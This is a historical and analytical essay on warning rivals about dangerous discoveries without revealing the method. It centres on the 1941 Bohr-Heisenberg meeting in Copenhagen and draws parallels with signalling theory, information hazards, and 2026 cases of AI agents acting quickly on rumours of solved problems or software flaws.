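# Warning a rival without giving away the details: the 1941 Bohr-Heisenberg meeting and hints of danger between AI developers

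## Why rival researchers hint at danger instead of describing it

Competing scientists and companies sometimes discover things that are dangerous for all of them, such as a new kind of weapon or a flaw in software that everyone uses. The discoverer may want to warn a rival, so that the rival takes precautions or leaves the work alone, but rarely wants to reveal how to reproduce the discovery. Werner Heisenberg, a leading physicist in Germany's wartime uranium research, may have been in this position when he visited Niels Bohr in occupied Copenhagen in September 1941. In late 2026, frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, faced a similar choice over weaknesses in encryption.

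A full description of a danger is the clearest warning, but it also teaches the rival the method behind it. Silence protects the method but may leave the rival unprepared for the danger. A hint is an attempt to avoid both outcomes. It leaves its main point unstated, in the hope that an expert will infer the danger but not the method. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on how much an expert can work out from very little, and on whether a competitor has any reason to believe a warning that would benefit the sender even if it were false.

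### What a warning can contain

A warning about a discovery can convey four different things. With an atomic bomb as the example, they are:

- that something is possible ("a bomb of this kind would work"). Knowledge that something can be done, without knowledge of how, is existence information;
- how to do it (which material, how to purify it, how much of it);
- how dangerous it is ("one of these would destroy a city");
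- what the sender intends ("my country is building one", or "I am trying to stop it").

A sender who fears helping a rival would like to convey only the danger and perhaps the sender's intentions. This is hard because a warning about danger nearly always reveals that the dangerous thing is possible. For example, saying that a bomb would destroy a city implies that such a bomb could exist. Intentions are hard to convey because the receiver cannot see them and the sender can change them after announcing them. Game theorists treat intentions as a separate topic, and Sobel's survey *Signaling Games* (2007) has one section on verifiable information and another on communication about intentions.

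Existence information can help a receiver with the right skills reproduce an invention, though it is mostly harmless to share with anyone else. Galileo, for example, did not invent the telescope. In a passage of 1610 reproduced in the Edward Worth Library's *Galileo and the Telescope*, he recalled hearing a report that someone in the Low Countries had constructed a spyglass. After a letter from Paris confirmed it, he set out to build a similar instrument and soon did, using the theory of refraction (the bending of light as it passes through glass). The Dutch government had already noticed the problem in October 1608, when it refused the spectacle maker Hans Lipperhey a patent because others could easily copy his instrument, or even construct it from a description. News of a spyglass was a little more than existence information, since a listener could guess that it contained lenses, but Galileo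 still had to work out which ones.

### A rumour and 88 hours

A case from September 2026 can be examined closely because its timing is known almost to the hour. The Navier–Stokes problem is to determine whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and solving it carries a million-dollar prize. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company heard rumours on 1 September that someone had solved two of these problems. It had been training an unusually strong new model since 28 August, and it now set teams of AI agents to work on every open Millennium problem and a few others. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium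 problems to Navier–Stokes, where a group of about 10,000 found a solution on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started.

The rumour was wrong. It was a garbled report of work by Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, who had solved a different version of the Euler problem. OpenAI learned this only when it contacted them after finishing its own proof. The rumour had set off a very large effort. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) put the cost at $15 million if the agents' output is priced at the public rates for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model.

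It is harder to say how much the rumour contributed to the proof. Quanta Magazine reported that both teams relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed, so OpenAI did not start from nothing. Buckmaster also disputes that only the bare news got out. Scientific American reported his allegation that rumours of the pair's method had reached OpenAI, and in the statement that Willison quotes, he adds that the two had put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of this work before it was released, though it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Both sides agree that OpenAI's effort began after the news came out. With a much stronger model, the company would probably have tried these problems eventually, so the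 rumour most plausibly changed when it did so.

In software, the time between learning that a flaw exists and finding it has become even shorter. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Willison, 2026) relays a case described in August 2026 by Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml. Developers had shared a repair for discussion, and within about ten minutes somebody was probing Madhavapeddy's website for the flaw. Developers normally discuss a repair for a few days, and Madhavapeddy considers a release within a week or two reasonable, so the probes began well before a repaired version would normally be out. A proposed repair reveals more than a rumour because it shows which lines of code have changed. But Madhavapeddy's broader point was that coding agents can now work from the slightest hint, which anyone warning others about a flaw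 has to take into account.

### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the general problem in *Information Hazards* (2011). An information hazard is a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom sorted these hazards partly by the kind of information being shared. A blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon is a data hazard. An idea hazard needs no such detail, and his example is the idea of using fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance "a suitably prepared developer requires". He added that merely demonstrating that something is possible can make others more likely to replicate it. The same sentence can save a prepared listener years of work but be useless to someone else, and the sender often does not know how prepared the listener is.

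Bostrom's attention hazard is the risk that information anyone could look up may still become more dangerous when somebody draws attention to it. An adversary has countless ways of doing harm to choose from, and pointing to one shortens the search. In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote to a colleague about biological and chemical weapons that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, which quotes the message, suggests that he may have had the US defence secretary William Cohen in mind. In 1997 Cohen had held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same quantity of anthrax could kill half of Washington. But the former CIA director George Tenet traced al-Qaeda's interest to a Japanese cult's nerve gas attack in 1995. Al-Qaeda was badly prepared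 to act on the idea, and the first microbiologist on the project never obtained a dangerous strain.

Bostrom observed that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. Hinting carries this risk because a hint shows that the speaker is holding something back. Bostrom also described signalling hazards, in which words or actions reveal some hidden quality of the person behind them. A physicist who warns a foreign colleague about atomic bombs reveals, whatever else he says, that physicists in his country are thinking about them.

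Even so, Bostrom did not recommend secrecy as a rule. He thought that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to carry on as if it did not exist, and he noted that restrictions on information have often served special interests. He also pointed out that partial information is sometimes the source of the danger, and that the remedy may then be to say more. He had in mind cases like one-sided information in markets, but a hint is also partial information, deliberately so, and someone who hears only half of a plea for restraint may take it for a threat.

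### Why a rival would believe it

A receiver who understands a hint still has to decide whether it is true, and most hints are cheap talk, meaning statements that the speaker can make without giving anything up and that nobody can check. Cheap talk can still be informative when the speaker has no reason to lie. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of Sally, who is applying to an employer with a demanding job and an undemanding one to fill. If Sally would find the undemanding job dull were she highly able, and the demanding one unbearable were she less able, the employer can believe what she says about her ability. But if the demanding job pays enough more that Sally wants it whatever her ability, she will always claim to be able, and the employer learns nothing from the claim. When the two sides' interests agree only in part, talk can still carry some meaning if it stays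 imprecise.

A warning between competitors often resembles Sally's claim about the better-paid job. A company gains when its rival slows down, so it has a motive to announce a danger whether or not it has found one. But bluffing is risky, because a rival that hears something is possible may hurry to build it.

A sender whose word is not enough can use a costly signal, an action that receivers believe because it would not be worthwhile for someone whose message was false. Sally, for example, might complete a course of study so hard that a less able person would not think the better job worth the effort. A sender can also use verifiable disclosure, which means offering evidence that the receiver, or someone the receiver trusts, can check. A used-car seller does this by inviting the buyer's own mechanic to inspect the engine. For a dangerous discovery, verifiable disclosure is the most persuasive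 option but also the most hazardous, because the best evidence that a method works is usually the method itself.

Unlike these stronger forms, a hint gives its sender deniability, the ability to claim an innocent meaning if challenged. Lee and Pinker, in *Rationales for Indirect Speech*, explain this with a driver who wants to bribe a policeman but doesn't know whether he is corrupt. If the driver openly offers a bribe, an honest officer will arrest him. If he only wonders aloud whether the fine could be taken care of on the spot, a corrupt officer can accept and an honest one can let the remark pass. A scientist who speaks to a colleague on the other side of a war may be in a similar position, risking a charge of treason instead of bribery.

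The ambiguity that protects someone who hints also makes the hint less informative. A likelihood ratio measures how informative a message is by comparing how probable it is under one explanation with how probable it is under a rival explanation. Suppose drivers who mean to bribe a police officer make an ambiguous remark three times as often as drivers who are only curious about procedure. The ratio is three, and an officer who had put the chance of a bribe at one in ten should raise it to one in four. The more natural the remark would be from an innocent driver, the closer the ratio comes to one. At one, the driver is perfectly safe, but the officer has learned nothing, so the driver has failed to offer a bribe.

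### Reactors, bombs and plutonium

The early cases of warnings between rivals concern uranium. When a neutron, an uncharged particle, strikes the nucleus of a uranium atom, the nucleus can split in two. The chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered this process, called fission, in Berlin in December 1938. Each fission releases tens of millions of times as much energy as a chemical reaction between two atoms. It also releases two or three neutrons, which can split more nuclei in a self-sustaining chain reaction.

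Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, forms of one element whose nuclei differ in weight. About 99.3 per cent of it is uranium-238, which mostly absorbs neutrons without splitting. Only about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, which splits readily. A uranium bomb needs material containing far more uranium-235 than uranium-238. It also needs enough of that material in one place, because too many neutrons escape from a small piece to sustain a chain reaction. The smallest amount that can sustain one is called the critical mass. Separating the isotopes is hard because they behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so engineers have to exploit a weight difference of little more than one per cent. One wartime method forced a gas containing uranium through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross slightly faster. Each barrier raised the share of uranium-235 by less than half a per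 cent of its previous value, so a plant needed thousands of them in sequence.

A reactor holds the chain reaction steady, so that on average one neutron from each fission causes another fission. It can run on natural uranium if its builders add a moderator, such as graphite or heavy water, to slow the neutrons down, because slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily. A bomb uses fast neutrons and lets the reaction multiply unchecked. Around eighty doublings, within roughly a millionth of a second, split about a kilogram of uranium before the explosion scatters the rest. A reactor that depends on slow neutrons cannot do this, because if it ran out of control it would heat up and break apart long before the reaction had multiplied that far.

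Yet a reactor can lead to a bomb by another route. When uranium-238 absorbs a neutron inside a reactor, it turns into plutonium over the following days. Plutonium splits about as readily as uranium-235, and because it is a different element from uranium, chemists can extract it from the used fuel without sorting isotopes. A physicist who mentioned a reactor to a foreign colleague in 1941 might therefore have been talking about a source of power or a weapon, and a colleague who had never thought of plutonium could hardly have told which.

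Hindsight tends to hide such ambiguities, so with any warning between rivals it helps to ask separately what the sender meant, what the receiver understood at the time, what information leaked, and what the receiver then did. The answers can differ. For example, a receiver can completely misread the sender's purpose and still learn that a bomb is possible.

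## Copenhagen, September 1941: the evidence for what was said

Nobody else heard the private conversation between Heisenberg and Bohr, and no record from the time describes what they said. Their detailed accounts date from 1957 and later, when atomic bombs had destroyed two cities and both men had reason to care how people told the story. Some papers from the week of the visit survive and establish most of the dates and something of the mood, so we can check a few of the later memories against them.

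### A visit by way of a propaganda institute

Bohr and Heisenberg met in 1922, when Heisenberg was a student. Heisenberg then moved between Göttingen and Bohr's institute in Copenhagen while he helped to create quantum mechanics, the theory of how matter behaves at the scale of atoms. Two weeks into the war, Heisenberg (1939) wrote to thank Bohr for his friendship, because he did not know whether they would meet again.

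Germany occupied Denmark in April 1940. For the first three years the occupiers pretended that the Danes had invited them, and they largely left Danish Jews alone. Bohr, whose mother was Jewish, was able to keep running his institute until autumn 1943, when he fled to escape arrest.

The German government controlled trips like Heisenberg's. Schauer (2008) explains in *Das Treffen zwischen Niels Bohr und Werner Heisenberg in Kopenhagen 1941* that a German scholar who wanted to lecture abroad needed approval from the education ministry, which consulted Nazi Party offices about him. On arrival he had to report to the German mission, and afterwards he might have to describe the attitudes of the people he had met. Heisenberg's host was the German Scientific Institute in Copenhagen, which the Foreign Ministry ran to spread German influence in Denmark.

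Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a younger physicist in the German uranium project, did much to arrange the visit. His father was the second most senior official in the Foreign Ministry. Weizsäcker had lectured in Copenhagen in March 1941 with some success, and German officials there then wanted him to return in the autumn with Heisenberg for an astrophysics conference. He helped plan it and wrote to Bohr in August that both would come, though Heisenberg did not yet have permission. Two ministries disagreed about whether Heisenberg should go until the Party Chancellery approved the trip, with conditions.

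Schauer reconstructs the week from two documents that Heisenberg wrote at the time, a report to the education ministry and a letter to his wife:

- Monday 15 September: Heisenberg arrives by train from Berlin.
- Tuesday 16 September: he visits the Copenhagen observatory and contacts his colleagues at Bohr's institute.
- Wednesday 17 September: he spends the evening at Bohr's home.
- Thursday 18 September: he walks by the harbour with Weizsäcker in the morning, and gives a short talk in Danish at Bohr's institute.
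- Friday 19 September: the conference opens, and he lectures on cosmic rays.
- Saturday 20 September: he has lunch at the German legation and spends the evening at Bohr's home with Weizsäcker.
- Sunday 21 September: he returns to Berlin.

He also called on Bohr late on either Monday or Tuesday evening.

Bohr and his staff boycotted the conference. Danish physicists later remembered the visitors with some bitterness. Schauer relays their recollections that Heisenberg ate lunch at Bohr's institute several times, showed pleasure at the German advance into Russia and called war a "biological necessity". Weizsäcker brought the director of the German institute past the secretary and into Bohr's office without warning. Bohr had been avoiding the director, partly because he feared the Danish resistance would take him for a collaborator.

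### What Heisenberg risked

Heisenberg believed that German agents were watching Bohr and that anything Bohr said about him would probably get back to Germany. He therefore tried, as he recalled in *Two Letters from Werner Heisenberg to Robert Jungk* (1956 and 1957), to keep to "a level of allusions that would not immediately endanger my life". Klaus Gottstein, a physicist who had worked under Heisenberg in Munich, argues in *New insights?* (2002) that the danger was real, because merely telling Bohr about a German nuclear programme could count as treason, punishable by death.

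Heisenberg also had good reason to want deniability. In 1937 an SS newspaper called him a "white Jew" for teaching modern theoretical physics, and the Gestapo investigated him for about a year before Heinrich Himmler cleared him. Bohr suspected German surveillance too, and later wrote that he had been reticent because of it. So Heisenberg was hinting to someone who had decided to reveal nothing and was unlikely to ask what he meant.

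### What each man knew

In Leipzig, Heisenberg's group was testing small assemblies of uranium and heavy water. The American Institute of Physics' *Bohr-Heisenberg Meeting* dates the group's first evidence of neutron multiplication to spring 1941. Neutron multiplication means more neutrons come out of an assembly than go in, a sign that a larger one could sustain a chain reaction. The historian David Cassidy wrote in *Physics Today* in 2000 that the group was only approaching this result in August 1941 and confirmed it the following spring. By either account, the Germans had promising measurements but no working reactor. They were short of uranium, heavy water and staff, and several scientists were also doing other research.

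By then the German physicists had also thought of plutonium. Heisenberg credited the idea to Weizsäcker, though Fritz Houtermans, a physicist working in Berlin, had reached it as well. A reactor could produce plutonium, so work on a reactor was now partly work on a bomb. Heisenberg later said that from September 1941 the Germans saw "an open road ahead of us, leading to the atomic bomb". In his letter to Jungk he described that road as extremely long. Huge reactors would have had to run for years, and nobody in the project knew how to separate useful amounts of uranium-235 in wartime Germany. The two statements are compatible, because he could have known how a bomb might be made without expecting Germany to make one during the war.

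Segre (2012), in *Niels Bohr and His Physics Institute*, credits Bohr with the insight that the observed fission took place in the rare isotope uranium-235. Bohr later wrote that from then on he saw a bomb made from separated uranium as an obvious possibility. He also recalled describing the effects of such a bomb in a public lecture in Birmingham in June 1939, and adding that nobody could tell how soon engineers would overcome the difficulties. According to Aaserud (2006), in *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'*, Bohr did not believe in 1941 that anyone could build a bomb before the war ended. He knew nothing of the British and American work.

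Bohr may not have thought of plutonium. Bernstein, a physicist who has written on the German project, quotes Heisenberg describing it as an explosive "of equally unimaginable force", and adds that Heisenberg told Bohr none of this. Neither man's account of the conversation mentions plutonium. If it did not come up, Bohr was judging the prospects of a German bomb by the difficulty of separating isotopes, while Heisenberg had a second route to a bomb in mind.

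### The letter to Elisabeth Heisenberg

Heisenberg wrote to his wife, Elisabeth, on the Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday of his visit, and posted the letter in Berlin on his way home. Her estate released it in June 2003. The journalist Thomas Powers, introducing it in The New York Review of Books, called it the earliest document recording the visit and pointed out that Heisenberg obviously had the censors in mind. The letter does not mention uranium or bombs, but Heisenberg promised to tell Elisabeth everything when he got home, so the omission is no evidence that he and Bohr did not discuss them.

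According to the letter, Heisenberg spent three evenings at Bohr's home, and on the first the two sat alone until after midnight. Heisenberg was troubled that even Bohr could not "separate out thinking, feeling, and hating" when they talked politics. He wrote that on the Wednesday it naturally fell to him to "defend our system". This is contemporary support for part of what the Danes later held against him, though he did not write that he had predicted a German victory. The last evening was pleasant; Bohr read aloud and Heisenberg played a Mozart sonata.

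The time and place of the conversation about bombs are much less certain. The first entry is headed "Tuesday night", but in it Heisenberg describes his journey and then a late walk through the city to Bohr. Schauer concludes that he was describing Monday evening, and that the private talk probably took place then. That would fit Heisenberg's later memory of an evening walk near Bohr's home. It would also mean that the two men spent two more evenings together afterwards, which suggests that the talk did not cause an immediate break.

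Bohr, however, remembered the conversation taking place in his room at the institute, and Heisenberg's letter mentions a visit there on the Thursday. Weizsäcker recalled in the 1980s that Heisenberg had told him about the talk after coming back from it. Weizsäcker's report on the trip begins only on Thursday, the day his name first appears in Heisenberg's letter. Thursday therefore fits Bohr's and Weizsäcker's accounts, while the first evening fits Heisenberg's. There may have been two conversations that Bohr, Heisenberg or both later merged. On either date, the private talk came before Weizsäcker insulted Bohr by bringing the German institute's director into his office during the conference, so the insult cannot explain how Bohr behaved in the talk.

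Another piece of evidence from the time is a letter Heisenberg wrote to Hermann Heimpel, a historian in Leipzig, on 1 October 1941, ten days after leaving Copenhagen. In the passage Cassidy quotes, Heisenberg wrote that people might one day recognise that they "possess the power to destroy the earth completely". He was clearly thinking about the subject, but the passage doesn't indicate what he had told Bohr.

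### Heisenberg's letters to Robert Jungk

In August 1947 Heisenberg, accompanied by a British officer, visited Bohr at his country house, and they spent an evening discussing their 1941 conversation. By Heisenberg's account, they agreed only that it had gone badly, and they soon felt it was better to leave the past alone. In a statement from about 1948, he said his purpose in 1941 had been to ask Bohr whether a physicist had "the moral right" to work on atomic energy. He was therefore giving this explanation well before any book made it famous. But the moral question appears in his account only after Hiroshima, and Cassidy found no sign in wartime sources that it had troubled him.

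The book was *Brighter than a Thousand Suns*, a history of the atomic scientists that the journalist Robert Jungk published in German in 1956. Heisenberg's first letter to him, in November, was mostly a list of corrections. In it he denied having belonged to the resistance against Hitler, and wrote that he felt ashamed before those who had. Jungk then asked about Copenhagen, and Heisenberg answered on 18 January 1957 with his fullest account so far.

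As Heisenberg remembered it, he opened by asking, somewhat casually, whether physicists were justified in working on uranium in wartime, when progress might have grave consequences for the technology of war. Bohr looked startled and asked whether Heisenberg really believed fission could produce weapons. Heisenberg "may have replied" that he knew it was possible in principle but would take an enormous technical effort, which one could hope would not succeed during this war. Heisenberg thought Bohr was so shocked that he took this as news of great German progress. Heisenberg tried to correct the impression and failed. He then asked whether all physicists might agree not to attempt atomic bombs. Bohr thought this hopeless, since physicists everywhere would naturally work on weapons for their own countries.

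Heisenberg hedged nearly every sentence of this account and warned at the end that the wording could not be accurate. He also placed the visit in late October, more than a month too late. He called his excessive caution a mistake, and he acknowledged that the Americans had by far the better chance of building a bomb, so that an agreement to stop would have been, to exaggerate a little, "a proposition in favor of Hitler". He might have left these admissions out if he had been trying to make himself look better. Schauer points out, however, that in early 1957 Heisenberg was taking part in the dispute over nuclear weapons for West Germany, where a reputation for wartime scruples would have given his views more weight.

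Jungk printed only an extract from the letter. It first appeared in the Danish edition of 1957, where Bohr read it. The American Repertory Theater's *What Really Happened in Copenhagen* quotes Gerald Holton, a Harvard historian of science who knew both men, as noting that Jungk left out "significant parts". Gottstein complains that Jungk kept only the praise for Jungk's own book. The extract did include Heisenberg's warning that his memory might be wrong. But Bohr read it in a book that claimed the German physicists had brought him a secret plan to prevent atomic weapons. Some of Bohr's indignation was at that claim, which Heisenberg had not made in his letter.

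### Bohr's unsent drafts

Bohr never published his own account of the meeting. In February 2002 his family released eleven documents, ten years earlier than planned. The Niels Bohr Archive's *Release of documents relating to 1941 Bohr-Heisenberg meeting* describes ten of them as drafts or notes by Bohr and the other as a letter from Heisenberg thanking him for a birthday greeting. Document 1 was found in Bohr's copy of Jungk's book and dates from late 1957 or early 1958. Documents 2 to 5 concern Heisenberg's sixtieth birthday in December 1961 and barely mention the visit. Documents 6 to 11 describe the meeting in some detail and probably come from the last two years of Bohr's life. He died in November 1962 without sending any of the drafts.

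Rollins College's *Bohr to Heisenberg 1956* reproduces an English text of Document 1, in which Bohr told Heisenberg he was amazed at how far Heisenberg's memory had deceived him. Bohr wrote that he himself remembered "every word of our conversations". By his account, Heisenberg and Weizsäcker were both certain that Germany would win and thought it foolish of the Danes to refuse German offers of cooperation. Heisenberg then spoke "in vague terms" in Bohr's room, but in a way that convinced Bohr that "under your leadership, everything was being done in Germany to develop atomic weapons". Heisenberg saw no need to discuss details, since he had spent two years working more or less exclusively on the preparations. Bohr recalled that he listened without speaking.

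In later drafts, which Durrani (2002) summarises in *New letters expose war-time secrets*, Bohr also recalled Heisenberg's conviction that atomic weapons would decide the war if it did not end in a German victory. He repeatedly wondered who in the German government had authorised Heisenberg to raise such a secret matter. He also suggested, rather kindly, that Heisenberg's memory had changed as Germany's fortunes did. But Holton quotes him as finding it "incomprehensible" that Heisenberg now claimed to have hinted that German physicists would do all they could to prevent atomic weapons.

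Bohr was confident in his memory, but not every detail of his account can be taken on trust. Finn Aaserud, the archive's director, warned that Bohr wrote these documents sixteen years or more after the meeting, mostly in reaction to what others had written or asked, and that he repeatedly got its date wrong. Document 1 contains two errors. Bohr wrote that he had understood the role of uranium-235 three years before the visit, which was before fission was discovered. He also wrote that he reached England the year after the visit, when he actually arrived two years after it. These errors give little reason to doubt that he grasped the main point, but they undermine his claim to remember "every word". Bohr himself described the draft's most damaging statement, that everything was being done in Germany to develop atomic weapons, as an impression he formed from vague remarks.

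An earlier note in the Niels Bohr Archive, *Notes in Erik Bohr's handwriting, 1954* (Erik was one of Bohr's sons), records a "confidential report from Heisenberg about the German preparation of atomic weapons", which Bohr immediately tried to pass on to England through Sweden. The note is short, but it predates Jungk's book by two years, so annoyance at the book cannot have produced this memory.

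Another son, the physicist Aage Bohr, published the family's only account before 2002, *The War Years and the Prospects Raised by the Atomic Weapons* (1967). He wrote that Heisenberg brought up the military uses of atomic energy in a private conversation, and that his father came away thinking Heisenberg expected them to decide the war if it dragged on. Aage did not hear the conversation. Physics World reported that Aaserud was convinced Aage had seen his father's drafts before writing, and the Niels Bohr Archive lists Document 9 as notes Aage took at his father's dictation. His article therefore adds little independent support. It differs from Document 1 on one detail. Aage wrote that his father had voiced scepticism on technical grounds, whereas Bohr remembered saying nothing.

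### The two accounts compared

The table sets Heisenberg's 1957 letter against the drafts and Aage Bohr's article.

| Point | Heisenberg | Niels and Aage Bohr | Who supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who raised the subject | Heisenberg, by asking whether the work was right | Heisenberg | Both sides |
| Whether a bomb was possible | Yes, in principle | Yes, and Germany was working on one | Both sides, on possibility |
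| Whether the effort was too great for this war | Probably, and one could hope so | No such remark; a bomb could decide a long war | Heisenberg only |
| Whether physicists should hold back together | He asked if all of them could agree to | No plan and no hint of one | Heisenberg only |
| What Bohr's reaction meant | Shock, which led him to overestimate German progress | Caution, and alarm at a German race for the bomb | Disputed |

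Both men remembered that Heisenberg brought up atomic weapons and treated them as possible, so this is about as well established as anything in the story. Bohr had already lectured on the possibility, so Heisenberg told him nothing new about whether the physics allowed such weapons. But Bohr did learn that Heisenberg, Germany's leading theorist, had worked on the problem for two years and took it seriously. Even that was not entirely new, because Aage Bohr recalled that rumours of German efforts had already reached Copenhagen and that the visit strengthened them.

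The remark about the enormous technical effort matters most for Heisenberg's reputation, because it could have turned an alarming message into a reassuring one. It fits what he believed about the German project at the time, so he had no need to invent it, but it is unclear whether he said it. Bohr's account contains nothing like it, and Heisenberg seems to have told the story in two ways. In the 1957 letter, he made the remark together with his statement that a bomb was possible. But in 1969 Gottstein asked him about the visit and dictated the answer into a recorder immediately afterwards. In *New insights?*, Gottstein writes that Bohr broke off the conversation before Heisenberg could add that the technology was difficult. Gottstein published this 33 years later and as a summary, so the discrepancy may be his. Otherwise, Heisenberg's later testimony undermines his earlier claim.

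There are also reasons to think Heisenberg put more stress on a bomb being possible than on how hard it would be to build. If Bohr seemed doubtful, Heisenberg had to persuade him that the danger was real before they could discuss what to do about it. Gottstein explains the remark about two years of work this way. Bohr also recalled in Document 6 that Heisenberg insisted he knew what he was talking about.

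Even so, in both accounts the bomb is some way off and its importance depends on how long the war lasts. Heisenberg recalled hoping that a bomb would come too late for this war, and Bohr recalled him expecting it to decide the war if the fighting went on long enough. Heisenberg could have remembered a single remark of that kind as reassuring, while Bohr remembered it as a threat. This is a guess, but it doesn't require either man to have made anything up. Bohr already thought the technical obstacles were immense, so he could easily have forgotten a mention of them that told him nothing new.

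The evidence for a proposal of joint restraint is weaker still. Neither man's account supports Jungk's claim of a secret plan. In his letter, Heisenberg described only asking whether physicists might all agree not to try, and he remembered Bohr's answer. Aage Bohr denied that anyone mentioned such a plan, either then or when the German physicist Hans Jensen visited later. Gottstein calls that denial "quite true, also according to Heisenberg", because Heisenberg had meant to ask about an agreement but never got the chance. In Gottstein's version, the two men disagree only about what Heisenberg wanted to say, which Bohr could not have known, and not about what was said.

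Heisenberg's account is also odd if he was mainly afraid of being reported. By his own recollection, he told Bohr fairly plainly that a bomb was possible and that he knew it, which was the most dangerous thing he could have told a foreigner. He was most guarded afterwards, when he tried to correct Bohr's impression of German progress. Bohr therefore heard the frightening part of the hint openly but had to infer the part that was supposed to reassure him.

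Bohr objected most directly to Heisenberg's interpretation of his reaction. In Document 1 he called it "a quite peculiar misunderstanding" to read his silence and gravity as shock at hearing that a bomb could be made. He wrote that he had kept quiet because a great matter for mankind was at stake and because, despite their friendship, he and Heisenberg represented opposite sides in a mortal struggle. Any shock he showed was at the news, as he understood it, that Germany was racing to have atomic weapons first. The two accounts conflict less than Bohr's tone suggests, since Heisenberg had also written that Bohr left with the idea that Germany had made great progress. They disagreed about whether Heisenberg's words had justified that idea.

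Only Bohr could say what his silence meant, and his explanation fits what he had known since 1939. But it doesn't settle how much the visit changed his expectations. In early 1943 the British secretly invited him to join their scientific work, and he declined because, as Aaserud notes, he still did not think a bomb could be ready before the war ended. Apparently he had believed that Heisenberg was trying to build a bomb, but not that he would succeed in time.

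## How Bohr, the Allies and historians understood Heisenberg

Bohr took Heisenberg's remarks as news of a German bomb project. Allied physicists later had to judge Bohr's report without being able to question Heisenberg. Historians know far more about the German project than Bohr or the Allies did, but they still disagree about what Heisenberg wanted.

### From Copenhagen to Los Alamos

Bohr responded to the visit by checking his own physics. In 2002, the playwright Michael Frayn, whose play *Copenhagen* had revived public interest in the meeting, published some recollections by Bohr's colleague Stefan Rozental in The New York Review of Books. Rozental remembered Bohr being excited after the talk and quoting Heisenberg as saying he had joined the project "in the firm belief that it can be done". Bohr then reworked all his calculations at the blackboard. He remained unconvinced that a bomb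 was near, and said so in a letter to the British physicist James Chadwick when he turned down Britain's invitation in early 1943.

By late summer Bohr had partly changed his mind. In a second letter to Chadwick, which Bernstein describes, he accepted that solid pieces of uranium in a large tank of heavy water could produce nuclear energy. This device was a reactor, but Bohr assessed it as a bomb. He thought it might explode more powerfully than a chemical bomb but was probably too complicated to be worth making as a weapon, though he was less sure of this if the Germans could produce enough heavy water for a large number of bombs.

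He arrived in the United States that December with a drawing of it. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb programme (the Manhattan Project), was alarmed and insisted on a meeting, held at the Los Alamos laboratory on 31 December 1943. The physicists Hans Bethe and Edward Teller saw at once that the drawing showed a reactor, and they helped write a paper for Groves explaining that it could never explode like a bomb. Bethe remembered concluding that the Germans were "totally crazy" and wondering whether they meant to drop a reactor on London.

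Bethe and Teller were right about the physics, but a reactor can also make plutonium, and the Americans were building reactors for that purpose. Bernstein points out that Bohr learned of plutonium only after leaving Denmark, and that his warning to Chadwick would have been much more dire had he known earlier. By the time Heisenberg's hint reached Los Alamos, it had become a question about whether one particular device would explode. The physicists answered it correctly but took more reassurance from the answer than they should have.

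The drawing is lost, and the witnesses disagree about who made it. Bernstein, who first published the story, originally wrote that Heisenberg had given it to Bohr. Thomas Powers still believes this, because Bethe told him repeatedly that Bohr had said so. In a 2001 exchange with Bernstein, Powers suggested that Heisenberg drew the reactor to explain plutonium to a sceptical Bohr. If so, the explanation failed, because Bohr had still not heard of plutonium when he left Denmark two years later.

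Aage Bohr, his father's confidant, who travelled with him to Los Alamos, denied the story. In a 1989 letter to Powers, which Bernstein quotes, he wrote that Heisenberg "certainly drew no sketch of a reactor", and that the two men had not discussed how a reactor works. Bethe was less certain when he wrote to Bernstein than he had been with Powers. He was positive that there had been a drawing, but could not tell whether Heisenberg had made it or Bohr had drawn it from memory. Bernstein contacted every surviving participant in the meeting, and none of them could tell either.

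Bernstein now thinks the information came from Hans Jensen, the German physicist who visited Bohr in 1942 and again in the summer of 1943. Helmut Rechenberg, who kept Heisenberg's papers in Munich, conjectured that Jensen had a copy of a lecture on the reactor that Heisenberg gave in May 1943. Powers objected that this was "conjecture from first to last", since nobody, including Jensen, ever said he had supplied a drawing. But the timing supports Bernstein's explanation. Bohr's letter of early 1943 contains no sign of the design, and his letter of late summer, after Jensen's second visit, describes it. If Heisenberg had sketched it in 1941, it is hard to see why Bohr took two years to mention it.

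Whoever drew it, the sketch came too late to start the American project, which had been growing rapidly since 1942. Bohr later wrote that by the time he reached Britain in autumn 1943, intelligence reports had made it clear that Germany could not build a bomb before the war ended. *New insights?* notes that these reports did not affect the progress of the Manhattan Project.

### What Heisenberg may have wanted

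Powers argues that Heisenberg was looking for a way to keep atomic bombs from being built, as Jungk had claimed more dramatically. His best evidence is that Heisenberg told Bohr about the German programme. This was a serious breach of security, and Powers sees little reason for a man who only wanted Hitler to win to have taken that risk. Gottstein partly agrees, writing in *Heisenberg's Message to Bohr* (2001) that Heisenberg wanted to know whether the small international community of nuclear scientists could agree not to work on a bomb. But he rejects the idea that Heisenberg held back from building one on principle. Heisenberg thought a bomb could not be built before the war ended, so for him "the moral question simply did not arise".

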